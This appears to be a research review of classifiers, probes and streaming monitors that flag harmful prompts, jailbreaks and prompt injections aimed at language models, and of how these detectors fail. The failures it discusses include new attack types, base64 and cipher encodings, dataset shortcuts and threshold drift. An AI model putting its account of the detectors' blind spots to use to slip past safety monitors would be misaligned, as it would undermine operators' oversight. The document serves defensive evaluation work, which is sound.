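A probe can do well on a random split by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that scored each prompt solely by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97, given the sizes and shares Fomin lists. A classifier using Llama's activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time.

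This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the source. In a related classifier, Fomin found 14 features whose weight depended on a particular dataset, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. The gap was also 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, where the source alone doesn't determine the label. Part of the gap may come from pooling, because a different probe scored each left-out dataset and the pooled AUROC compares all these scores as if they were on the same scale.

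Recall also varied widely between datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when the Llama probe had not trained on them, it caught 91% of those in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tools' output, recall was 99% with Llama's activations and 0% with those of the smallest Qwen model. The best place to read the activations also depended on the dataset. Reading them at the end of the chat template instead of the end of the user's message raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on a set of malicious emails from 71% to 29%.

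Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the directions in the activations that best identify a dataset. Their effects on average accuracy ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. Removing the identifying directions lowered accuracy the most, probably because some of the information about harm lies along them.

### New attack methods

The success probes of Kirch and colleagues, which were trained to distinguish jailbreaks that work from jailbreaks that fail, often did worse than chance on an attack left out of training. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on the easier task of distinguishing jailbreak attempts from ordinary prompts, and got an AUROC of at least 0.99 every time.

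Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder BERT on public collections with 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. When they split the data at random into training and test sets, the classifier missed 1.7% of the jailbreaks. They then left each of five types of jailbreak out of training in turn. The classifier missed no prompts from two of the types, 4% from two others, and 8% from the type that gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. They describe this last type as the most distinct from the rest.

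Even in this test, the left-out types were less new than they seem. Three of the five belong to one group, in which the prompt claims special privileges for the user or the model, so the training data still contained types similar to each of them. The researchers also labelled most of the jailbreaks by type using classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some prompts of a left-out type were probably mislabelled and stayed in the training set.

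In one test, Fomin's study reduces the overlap between training and test data by leaving whole groups of datasets out of training. The probe's recall on plain harmful requests was 71.1% when only one of AdvBench and HarmBench was left out, but fell to 44.6% when both were. The same change lowered recall on jailbreaks by only one point, perhaps because several of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks.

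Another way to test a detector on new attacks is to train it on early prompts and test it on later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Its detector, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, reads only the prompt. After training on the first month's prompts, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

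Retraining every week prevented this decline, even without new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data with those labels. Over the whole period, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same as one retrained on true labels. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

The method works only if the detector already labels nearly all new prompts correctly. The table shows recall, in percent, at a false positive rate of 1%.

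| Set-up | No retraining | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining of a small added network only | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

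In the last three rows, retraining the detector on its own labels gave slightly worse results than leaving it unchanged, presumably because its mistakes became training data. The differences are small, and the unchanged detector's results have a margin of about two points, so it is safer to conclude that self-labelling brought no clear benefit in these set-ups.

The data may also make new attacks look more gradual than they are. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on one website. Piet and colleagues sampled these templates by popularity and combined them with different harmful requests, so a new template tends to appear many times, and a detector that recognises some of its early uses can learn to recognise the rest.

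Attacks of a different kind were much harder to detect. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods absent from the dataset. It flagged only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. A second system caught 79% and 51%, respectively, but it needs the model's response. If that response is harmful, the system combines the suspected jailbreak template with ten other harmful requests and checks whether those also jailbreak the model.

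None of these tests includes an attacker who adapts prompts to evade a particular classifier, so the results may overstate how well a classifier would do against such an attacker.

### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds

On prompts from an unfamiliar source, a score can become worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, less accurate as a probability, or poorly matched to its old threshold. Luo and colleagues measured these effects separately with a version of their attention score that uses all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on BeaverTails prompts and tested it on held-out BeaverTails prompts, WildJailbreak, and reworded and translated prompts.

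In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share of harmful prompts. The last two columns give F1 at the original threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold chosen using some labelled prompts from the new set.

| Test prompts | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, held out | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
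| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Translated and returned to English | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

On WildJailbreak, the ranking is still useful (AUROC 0.850), but F1 at the old threshold drops from 0.925 to 0.559. Luo and colleagues summarise such results by saying that thresholds fail before rankings do. Even the best possible threshold, however, would raise F1 only to 0.678, recovering about a third of the loss. The rest must come from the weaker ranking and from a different share of harmful prompts, since F1 depends on the base rate. When the researchers reweighted the data to equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, a threshold chosen on BeaverTails gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796.

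The standard calibration correction, fitted to BeaverTails, also helped on WildJailbreak, raising F1 to 0.667 without any labels from the new set. But on prompts translated out of English and back, it raised the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171. An operator can't know in advance whether an old correction will suit new traffic, and no such correction can fix a poor ranking.

Setting the threshold on harmless traffic has a similar weakness. The method worked on paraphrases, but on WildJailbreak a threshold set on harmless BeaverTails prompts caught only 3% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% for a threshold suited to WildJailbreak. The BeaverTails threshold was too high, which suggests that WildJailbreak's harmless prompts score lower than those from BeaverTails. An operator using it would have had fewer false alarms than planned but missed most of the attacks that could have been caught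 at the allowed false-alarm rate.

Performance on familiar prompts also didn't predict which classifier would do best on unfamiliar ones. Luo and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the same attention values, and all had an AUROC of about 0.98 on BeaverTails. Averaged over the shifted test sets, the AUROC was 0.75 for decision trees, 0.64 for a linear support vector machine and 0.55 for logistic regression.

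### Translations and encodings

The classifier kept an AUROC of about 0.8 on the Chinese and French prompts, although it had trained only on English. On Japanese, its AUROC was 0.228, so harmful prompts mostly scored below harmless ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the translations, which were unusually similar to one another, and don't treat the result as good evidence about Japanese. The two linear classifiers did even worse, with AUROCs between 0.01 and 0.08. Values this low mean that the classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong order, so the translation process probably left some difference between the groups that is unrelated to harm.

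Encodings were much more damaging. Luo and colleagues tested base64 and two ciphers that replace each letter with another. When they encoded both the harmful and the harmless prompts, the score's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as random guessing. Results were similar for four other target models.

Encoding only the harmful prompts produced an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. This is not evidence of robustness to encodings, because every encoded prompt in that test is harmful and every readable one is harmless, so a classifier can separate them just by detecting the encoding. A simple character statistic that ignores meaning reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on the same prompts, but only 0.513 on unencoded ones.

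A classifier that passes the one-sided test would presumably also flag a programmer's harmless base64 string. An operator may decide to block all encoded text, but that requires only a format check. Tests of attack templates can have the same problem, and so can tests of languages if all the French prompts are harmful and all the English ones are harmless.

### Failures that confidence doesn't reveal

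The researchers could measure these failures because they had labels for the new prompts. An operator watching live traffic has only the classifier's scores, and the average score can look normal even after the classifier has stopped reliably scoring harmful prompts above harmless ones. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, using a classifier that reads a model's activations and a model update that changes those activations.

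Researchers trained logistic regressions on activations from two Qwen models to detect toxic comments on news sites, then added random noise to the activations of the test comments. AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They reported that 72% of the wrong classifications had a confidence above 0.8.

Noise can make a logistic regression classifier's verdicts random while its confidence stays high, because confidence depends on how far the weighted sum lies from zero in either direction. If noise changes a sum of 2 to −2, the verdict flips but the confidence stays at 0.88.

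The study provides less evidence about how often real updates cause such a collapse. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a shift of about one degree, but this seems wrong for their main test. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers in a vector scaled to length 1. That noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which rotates the vector by about 31 degrees.

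They also report a collapse when they shifted every comment's activations by the same amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every score and should hardly change their order. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and list the size of real shifts as an open question. Whatever that size is, their advice to retest and retrain such classifiers after every model update still applies, because a probe has to match the model it reads.

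### New kinds of harm

Few tests leave a whole category of harm out of a guard's training data. A proper test would train the same guard twice, once with examples of a category such as financial fraud and once without, and compare its recall on fraud. Both runs are needed because some categories are harder to detect than others. If a guard trained without fraud examples catches 60% of fraud requests, that figure alone doesn't show whether the missing examples lowered its recall by 30 points or had no effect.

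Fomin's test without AdvBench and HarmBench doesn't fill this gap. It left plain harmful requests out of the training data, but jailbreaks asking for similar kinds of harm could remain.

*Poly-Guard* offers indirect evidence, because its categories may not match those in a guard's training data. It found that guards' performance varied widely between categories, and attributed this to some risks being underrepresented when the guards were developed. When harmful text came with an attack on the guard, the attack succeeded less often in severe categories. Such attacks succeeded against WildGuard 19.8% of the time on average, but almost never in the most serious categories. The study didn't control which categories were in the training data, so it can't separate the effect of missing examples from other causes, such as milder harms being harder to recognise.

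A guard that takes a written policy as input should handle new harms better than one with fixed categories. An operator can add a definition of the new harm to the policy, whereas a guard with fixed categories can catch it only if the text resembles something the guard already treats as unsafe. *SafePyramid* (2026) makes this argument and introduces a benchmark in which the guard receives a conversation and a set of rules, and must identify every rule the conversation violates. But this benchmark measures how well guards apply the rules they receive. Showing that a written policy helps with new harms would require comparing the two kinds of guard on categories absent from the training of both.

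*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests guards for images in a way that could also work for text. It tests them separately on families of policies used in training and on policy definitions left out of it. It also pairs cases in which the image is the same but the correct verdict changes with the policy, and gives a guard credit only if both verdicts are right. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice, so it fails every such pair, however well it recognises what the image contains.

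For text, the equivalent would be one instruction judged under two policies, such as a request for a violent scene that one company allows and another forbids. OpenAI's test with several policies at once is fairly close to this, but all the models it compared were given the policies as input, so it doesn't show whether they would do better than a guard with fixed categories on an unfamiliar harm.

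### A specialised domain

In a specialised service, both the text and the definition of an unwanted instruction can change. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studied 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students practise on simulated patients. There, "jailbreak" includes attempts to steer the conversation towards unprofessional or irrelevant topics. Many such messages would be harmless elsewhere, so a general harmfulness classifier would correctly let them through but would miss what this platform needs to detect.

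The researchers fine-tuned four encoders to rate each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. A second classifier then used the four ratings to predict whether the message was a jailbreak attempt. The data contained 2,302 messages from 158 conversations. The researchers kept 11 whole conversations, with 281 messages, for the final test, so that no conversation appeared in both training and testing.

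The most accurate of the seven second-stage classifiers on the final test was a random forest. In cross-validation, it had a recall of 90% and a precision of 91%. On the 11 new conversations, its recall fell to 82% and its precision to 75%. The reported figures imply that it caught 50 of 61 jailbreak attempts and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 220 messages.

The drop in precision can be explained by the lower share of jailbreak attempts in the final test, without the classifier raising false alarms more readily. Jailbreak attempts made up 22% of messages in that test, compared with about half in cross-validation, judging by the cross-validation results. If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same, this change alone would have lowered precision to about 74%, almost exactly the figure measured in the final test.

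The drop in recall may be partly real, because the encoders had probably trained on the messages used in cross-validation, which would make their ratings more accurate on them than on new conversations. But it may also be partly chance. With only 61 attempts, recall has a standard error of about 5 points, and more if attempts in the same conversation resemble one another.

The AUROC was 0.966 in cross-validation and 0.871 in the final test, but these values aren't comparable. The reported recall and false positive rate show that the second was calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of continuous scores.

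This study tested new conversations on one platform, so it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on general prompts would work in a clinic, or whether the study's own classifier would work elsewhere. To find out, an operator in a specialised field would need labelled examples from its own service. Those examples should include legitimate questions that a general guard may flag, such as a medical student's questions about overdoses and self-harm.

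## What is gained by reading the response

Classification is easier when the classifier can read some or all of the target model's response, because the response shows how the model handled the instruction and how the random sampling turned out. However, the model has to generate those tokens first, and if the chat displays text as it is generated, the user may see something harmful before the classifier flags it.

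| Decision point | What the classifier can read | What it still has to guess | What the user may see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The instruction, and perhaps the target's activations | How this model will react, and the random draw | Nothing |
| After the first tokens | The same, plus the opening of the response | Whether the rest turns harmful | A few words, unless the operator holds them back |
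| After the full response | Everything | Only whether the text counts as harmful | Nothing if the operator holds it back, otherwise all of it |

Operators can also check both the prompt and the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that first judges the prompt alone, then each segment of the output in the context of the conversation. The researchers used their ordinary input classifier for both jobs, without special training.

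### The same prompts given to seven models

In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to each of seven open-weight models (three Gemma, two Llama and two Qwen) with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified whether each response complied with a malicious intent. It gave no clear label for 56 responses, which left 41,944 prompt-response pairs. Of these, 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful.

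The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious. These labels agreed with the response labels on only 50.46% of pairs, mostly because the models rarely produced harmful responses. The reported counts imply that about 96% of the harmful responses answered prompts labelled malicious. Nearly 7% of the responses to those prompts were harmful, compared with at most 0.3% for the other prompts. Blocking every prompt labelled malicious would therefore have stopped almost all of the harm, but about 93% of the responses it prevented would have been safe.

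Of the 509 prompts that led to harm from at least one model, 18 led to harm from all seven, 159 from exactly one, and 43 from all three Gemma models and no others.

These counts limit what a single score per prompt can achieve across several target models. A classifier with perfect hindsight that flagged exactly those 509 prompts for all seven models would block 3,563 prompt-model pairs, of which 1,535 are harmful, for a precision of 43%. If it flagged only the 18 prompts on which every model failed, its precision would be 100% but its recall would be 8%. Flagging all but the 159 prompts that affected only one model would give a precision of 56%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 0.69.

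A shared score can't be calibrated for every model either. Gemma 3 27B responded harmfully to 6.2% of the prompts and Qwen 2.5 14B to 1.5%, so probabilities that are right on average for Gemma are about four times too high for Qwen.

Still, the models tended to fail on the same prompts. If they had failed independently, each at its own rate, about 1,370 prompts would have drawn at least one harmful response, instead of 509. Some prompts are riskier for most models, and a prompt-only classifier can learn to recognise them. Each model answered each prompt only once, so chance probably explains some of the differences between models.

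### Classifiers with and without the response

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts paired with their responses. They then tested each classifier on 6,998 new pairs, with and without the response. DeBERTa here is ProtectAI's injection detector, and LAYA is an encoder with a small decision head. Each cell gives the result without the response, then with it.

| Classifier | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
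|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.444 / 0.683 | 0.465 / 0.644 | 0.610 / 0.755 | 0.528 / 0.695 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.459 / 0.646 | 0.459 / 0.613 | 0.667 / 0.751 | 0.543 / 0.675 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 / 0.685 | 0.490 / 0.576 | 0.590 / 0.759 | 0.536 / 0.655 |
| LAYA | 0.510 / 0.706 | 0.478 / 0.603 | 0.614 / 0.715 | 0.538 / 0.654 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 / 0.885 | 0.071 / 0.749 | 0.851 / 0.876 | 0.132 / 0.807 |

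Reading the response raises AUPRC by 0.19 to 0.31 for the first four classifiers. The test set contains about 249 harmful responses. Prompt Guard 2 caught 166 of them with 196 false alarms from the prompt alone, and 187 with 118 false alarms when it also had the response. Llama Guard 3 did best with the response, catching 218 with 73 false alarms.

Some of the classifiers could use the response before any fine-tuning. WildGuard's AUPRC rose from 0.041 to 0.615 when it was given the response, because its developers had trained it to judge responses as well as prompts. DeBERTa, an injection detector, hardly improved (0.071 to 0.076).

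### What the comparison leaves open

All five classifiers in the experiment were trained on prompts with responses, and none on prompts alone. In one test, the researchers withheld the responses. A classifier that has learned to rely on the response may do badly without it, even if the prompt contains useful information.

This is almost certainly what happened to Llama Guard 3. Its AUPRC of 0.052 can't be the limit for these prompts, because LAYA reached 0.510 on the same ones. The gap between 0.052 and 0.885 therefore reflects how Llama Guard 3 was trained more than how much information the response adds. The gaps for the other four classifiers are more informative, but they too might shrink if those classifiers were trained on prompts with outcome labels. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier might do better.

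In these tests, the prompt-only classifier received the same text for all seven target models, so it had to give them the same score, whereas a response may reveal which model wrote it. Adding the target model's name to the classifier's input would be easy and would at least let it learn that the Gemma models failed more often.

Even without the name, the classifiers did worse than a shared score allows. The hindsight rule above has an F1 of 0.69 on the whole corpus, while the four better classifiers reached 0.53 to 0.54 without the response. So part of their shortfall must come from failing to recognise the risky prompts, not from differences between models.

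The low agreement between prompt and response labels is also an imperfect measure of how far H and Y differ, because "malicious" doesn't mean the same thing in every dataset. Of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious, only the 520 from AdvBench were labelled that way because they ask for something harmful. The other 2,658 come from two datasets in which "malicious" means prompt injection. Such a prompt may ask for nothing harmful, so a safe response to it doesn't show that the model resisted a harmful request. Agreement on the AdvBench prompts alone would be a better test, but the study reports only the pooled figure. This objection doesn't apply to the classifier results, which use the response labels.

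Those labels are uncertain. Two people checked 1,050 pairs, of which the judge had marked 163 as harmful. One person marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. If the second person was right, at least 60 of the judge's 163 harmful labels were wrong.

### Stopping a response partway

Mishra and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned classifiers only the first 10% of each response, then 20%, and so on. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78. The other four gained less because they already had 55% to 72% of their full-response AUPRC without any response. Most of their gain came from the first 10% of the response.

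A live monitor can't wait for 30% of a response, because the full length isn't known until the response ends. Cutting by percentage may also make the test easier, because a classifier could get part of its signal from the length of the excerpt. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 responses in which harmful responses average 416 words and safe responses to harmful prompts average 163. If the lengths are similar in the seven-model corpus, the first 10% would be about 42 words of a harmful response and 16 of a safe one.

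A monitor that checks each response repeatedly and stops it at the first alarm has more opportunities for false alarms than one that judges each response once. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a monitor. Li and colleagues measured the difference with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of the safe responses when it judged them once, at the end, but 36.8% when it ran after every token.

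A monitor trained specifically for partial responses, using labels for individual words, caught 97.2% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones. On average, it stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens.

FineHarm is a favourable test for early detection, however, because all but 160 of its 12,837 harmful responses answer harmful prompts. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 37.5% of the safe ones. The Qwen model that ran after every token had nearly the same rates, 98.4% and 36.8%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the model's flags depended mostly on the prompt.

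*HaloGuard 2.0* reports a direct test for this shortcut on 332 prompts, each with one response that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. The first version of the paper's streaming guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful response, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

The likely cause is the training data, in which 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token. The guard could do well on such data without using the later parts of the response. The developers retrained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new responses, including many matched pairs, then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. This raised the average F1 on six response benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. But averaging undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, the averaged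 model caught 47.6% of the responses that turn harmful partway, while the retrained model alone caught 72.6%.

A partial response can also be used to forecast the rest. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful a response is likely to become. To make a training label for a partial response y, they had other models continue it in M different ways and averaged a judge's scores:

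v(x, y) = (1/M) Σₘ J(x, y followed by continuation m),

where J is a score between 0 and 1. If y were empty and the target model wrote the continuations, v would be an estimate of p_m(x), the quantity that a prompt-only classifier tries to predict. StreamGuard's continuations came from four models, so its labels describe the average behaviour of that group and not the behaviour of a particular target.

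The largest StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9 on six response benchmarks, compared with 83.6 for the best guard that reads complete responses. In a separate test of 813 harmful responses, it raised an alarm by the end of the sentence marked as harmful in 92.6% of cases, raised one later in 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. But the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses, so the test provides little evidence about responses that begin harmlessly.

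### Predicting harm after one token

The closest alternative to predicting with no output is to let the target write a single token. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, using a classifier to predict from the target's activations whether the finished response will be harmful. Three judge models read the complete responses to provide the classifier's training labels.

ForeSight first fits a linear classifier to the activations at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. It keeps the activations with the largest weights, up to 35% of the total. It then groups the activations that rise and fall together across the training prompts and averages each group. In one test, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648. Finally, it gives more weight to the layers that predicted best on validation data, and a small neural network turns the result into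 a probability.

The table shows the average F1 on five datasets. The two guards read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response but were not trained on these labels, so their scores are only a rough reference. Latent Guard, the harmfulness probe discussed earlier, was retrained on the same labels as ForeSight.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B as target | Qwen3 8B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
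| Qwen3Guard 8B | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| Latent Guard, as reported | 62.6 | 48.5 |
| Latent Guard, recalculated | 62.3 | 71.7 |
| ForeSight | 73.1 | 76.7 |

The recalculated row corrects an apparent inconsistency in how the two methods were scored. ForeSight's scores average the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for safe ones. Latent Guard's reported scores match the F1 for harmful responses alone in all ten tests, which is much lower than that average when harm is rare. Recalculating from the reported accuracies puts both methods on the same scale. ForeSight's lead over Latent Guard on Qwen3 then shrinks from 28 points to 5, while its lead on Llama stays at about 11.

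Some of the results also rest on very few harmful responses. On HarmEval, one of the five datasets, Qwen3 gave only nine responses that all three judges marked as harmful. The reported scores imply that the test set contained 94 responses, one of them harmful. ForeSight flagged that response and one harmless one, which gives an F1 of 83.1. Its reported 26.5-point lead over the next best method on this dataset therefore depends on a single response.

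Wang and colleagues kept only the responses that all three judges agreed on, which removed 24% of Llama's responses and 13% of Qwen3's. The remaining cases are probably easier than real traffic. ForeSight also did much worse on unfamiliar data. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, its average F1 was 52 for Llama and 63 for Qwen3. A classifier that labels everything safe scores close to 50 on this measure when harm is rare.

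ForeSight's errors resemble those of prompt-only classifiers. It raised false alarms when the target model gave a safe answer to a sensitive prompt, and it missed harmful responses to prompts with jailbreak framing. It also missed some responses that surrounded harmful content with warnings.

One possible use is to try a different opening when the first token looks risky. On 25 prompts that had led to harmful responses from Llama, ForeSight found a low-risk first token for 21, and 17 of the resulting responses were safe. Wang and colleagues call this a preliminary check, and they did not compare it with simply sampling again, which would also have produced some safe responses.

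It is unclear how much ForeSight gains from the first token. Its accuracy was lower on activations from before that token, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the token adds information. But they trained the classifier on activations from after the token and applied it to the earlier ones without retraining. The comparison by Mishra and colleagues has the same weakness.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a separate probe for each of 20 positions in the prompt to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They studied four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probes predicted poorly through most of the prompt but improved sharply near its end, before the models had written anything. Probes on the first reasoning token's activations had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the word itself predicted almost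 nothing. These probes predict refusal, not harm, but the result suggests much of what ForeSight detects may be available before generation.

The first token can still help, because sampling it removes some of the randomness in the response. If a model that refuses a prompt half the time begins with an apology, it will probably refuse. To measure the gain, researchers would have to train two classifiers of the same design, one on activations from before the first token and one on activations from after it, and compare them on the same responses.

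## What prediction before generation costs and saves

A classifier that scores instructions before the target model answers has to run on every instruction, but it saves the compute needed for an answer only when it blocks the instruction. The same score can save much more compute in testing, because a tester can use it to choose which prompts to run.

### Counting operations

A common approximation for the computation a language model performs is

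operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens,

where the tokens include those it reads and those it writes. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses this formula, which leaves out a term that grows with the length of the text.

A target model with 70 billion parameters that reads 200 tokens and writes 500 performs 2 × 70 billion × 700, or 98 trillion, operations. A guard model with 8 billion parameters that reads the same 200 tokens performs 3.2 trillion, or 3.3% of the target's total. An encoder with 86 million parameters performs 0.035% of that total.

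The guard's share rises with the length of the prompt. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the answer still has 500, the share is 10.9%, close to the limit of 8/70, or 11.4%. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that input tokens are the vast majority of all tokens processed. A guard's policy text adds tokens too, though an operator can process the fixed part once and reuse the result.

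A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses the target model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

### Why delay differs from computation

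In the prefill step, a model processes a 200-token prompt in parallel, in a single pass. Writing a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes in a row, because each token depends on the ones before it. In every pass, the graphics processors have to load the model's parameters from memory, and when they serve few requests at once, this loading takes longer than the arithmetic.

Suppose the target's parameters take up 140 gigabytes and its processors can load 8,000 gigabytes per second. Each pass then takes at least 17.5 milliseconds, and a 500-token answer takes almost 9 seconds. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter guard takes up 16 gigabytes and runs on one processor that loads 2,000 gigabytes per second, so each of its passes takes 8 milliseconds. If the guard outputs its verdict in one token, it adds roughly a hundredth of a second. If it first generates 300 tokens of reasoning, it adds about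 2.4 seconds, although the number of operations it performs rises only from 3.3% to 8.2% of the target's.

An operator can hide the delay by running the guard and the target at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that small separate classifiers can run this way and needn't delay the target's first word. But the target then starts work on instructions the guard is about to block, so the operator saves less computation.

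Yang and colleagues measured the delay added by Prefix Probing, which reads only the prompt and scores possible openings for the answer. Across eight target models on a server with four graphics processors, it added 3 to 15 milliseconds. The server had cached the intermediate results the target computed while reading the prompt, so only the openings needed processing. Without this cache, the delay was 24 to 246 milliseconds. The method computes the same score either way, so the cache shouldn't affect its accuracy.

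The delay is short because the target processes the openings in parallel, but each opening still adds computation. A dozen openings of ten tokens each add 120 tokens for the target to process. In the example with a 70-billion-parameter target, this takes 17% as much computation as reading the prompt and writing the answer, or about five times as much as running the 8-billion-parameter guard.

### What a filter saves in deployment

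If F is the cost of running the filter on one request, G is the cost of reading and answering it, and b is the share of requests that the filter blocks, the expected cost per request is

C = F + (1 − b)G.

Without a filter, the computation is G, so the filter saves computation only if b is greater than F/G. The guard in the example would have to block more than 3.3% of all requests to save any. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of traffic, and at that rate the guard would raise the operator's total computation by 3.2%. That system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A broader filter would block more, but few services receive enough harmful requests to reach the break-even point.

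The formula also overstates the filter's savings, because the target would have refused many of the blocked requests in a few words. If a refusal takes 50 tokens instead of 500, blocking the request saves about a third as much compute, and the guard would have to block 9% of traffic to break even. A probe saves less per blocked request than a separate guard does, since the target must read the instruction before the probe can score it. But a probe uses so little compute that it could still break even by blocking 0.05% of traffic, though the net saving would be negligible.

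### What ranking saves in evaluation

Suppose a team looking for failures has 100,000 candidate prompts and counts a prompt as a failure if at least one of eight responses is harmful. Running every prompt eight times produces 800,000 responses.

The team first needs outcome labels to train a classifier that ranks the prompts. Labelling 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with eight responses each takes 80,000 responses. The team then scores the other 90,000 prompts and runs only the top fifth, which takes another 144,000 responses. The total is 224,000 responses, or 28% of the 800,000 needed to run every prompt.

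The ranking will miss some failures. Suppose 2% of prompts are failures, and the top fifth of the unlabelled prompts contains 70% of the failures among them. The team finds 200 failures while labelling and 1,260 afterwards, and misses 540. If it had generated the same number of responses, 224,000, from randomly chosen prompts, it would have found about 560 failures.

The next table changes only the number of candidate prompts.

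| Candidate prompts | Responses if the team runs everything | Responses with ranking, including labels | Failures found with ranking | Failures found at random for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 160,000 | 96,000 | 340 of 400 | 240 |
| 100,000 | 800,000 | 224,000 | 1,460 of 2,000 | 560 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 1,664,000 | 14,060 of 20,000 | 4,160 |

The share of responses saved is (1 − s)(1 − n/N), where N is the number of candidates, n is the number labelled and s is the share of the rest that the team runs. If the team labels 10,000 candidates, labelling reduces the possible saving by half when there are 20,000 candidates, but by only 1% when there are a million.

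Scoring adds little computation. If the team uses the 8-billion-parameter guard, scoring 90,000 prompts takes as much computation as generating about 2,900 responses with the 70-billion-parameter target. Judging adds more, since an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads each prompt and response needs 11% as much computation as the target. But the team judges every response it generates, with or without a ranking, so judging doesn't change the percentage saved.

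For small models, labels take little compute to produce in absolute terms. Kirch and colleagues report that generating responses to their 10,800 jailbreak prompts, recording the activations and labeling the results with a judge model took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. They used five target models, and it is unclear whether the 10 hours covers one or all five. At that pace, 80,000 responses would take about 74 hours if it covers one model and 15 if it covers all five. A 70-billion-parameter target would take roughly ten times as long.

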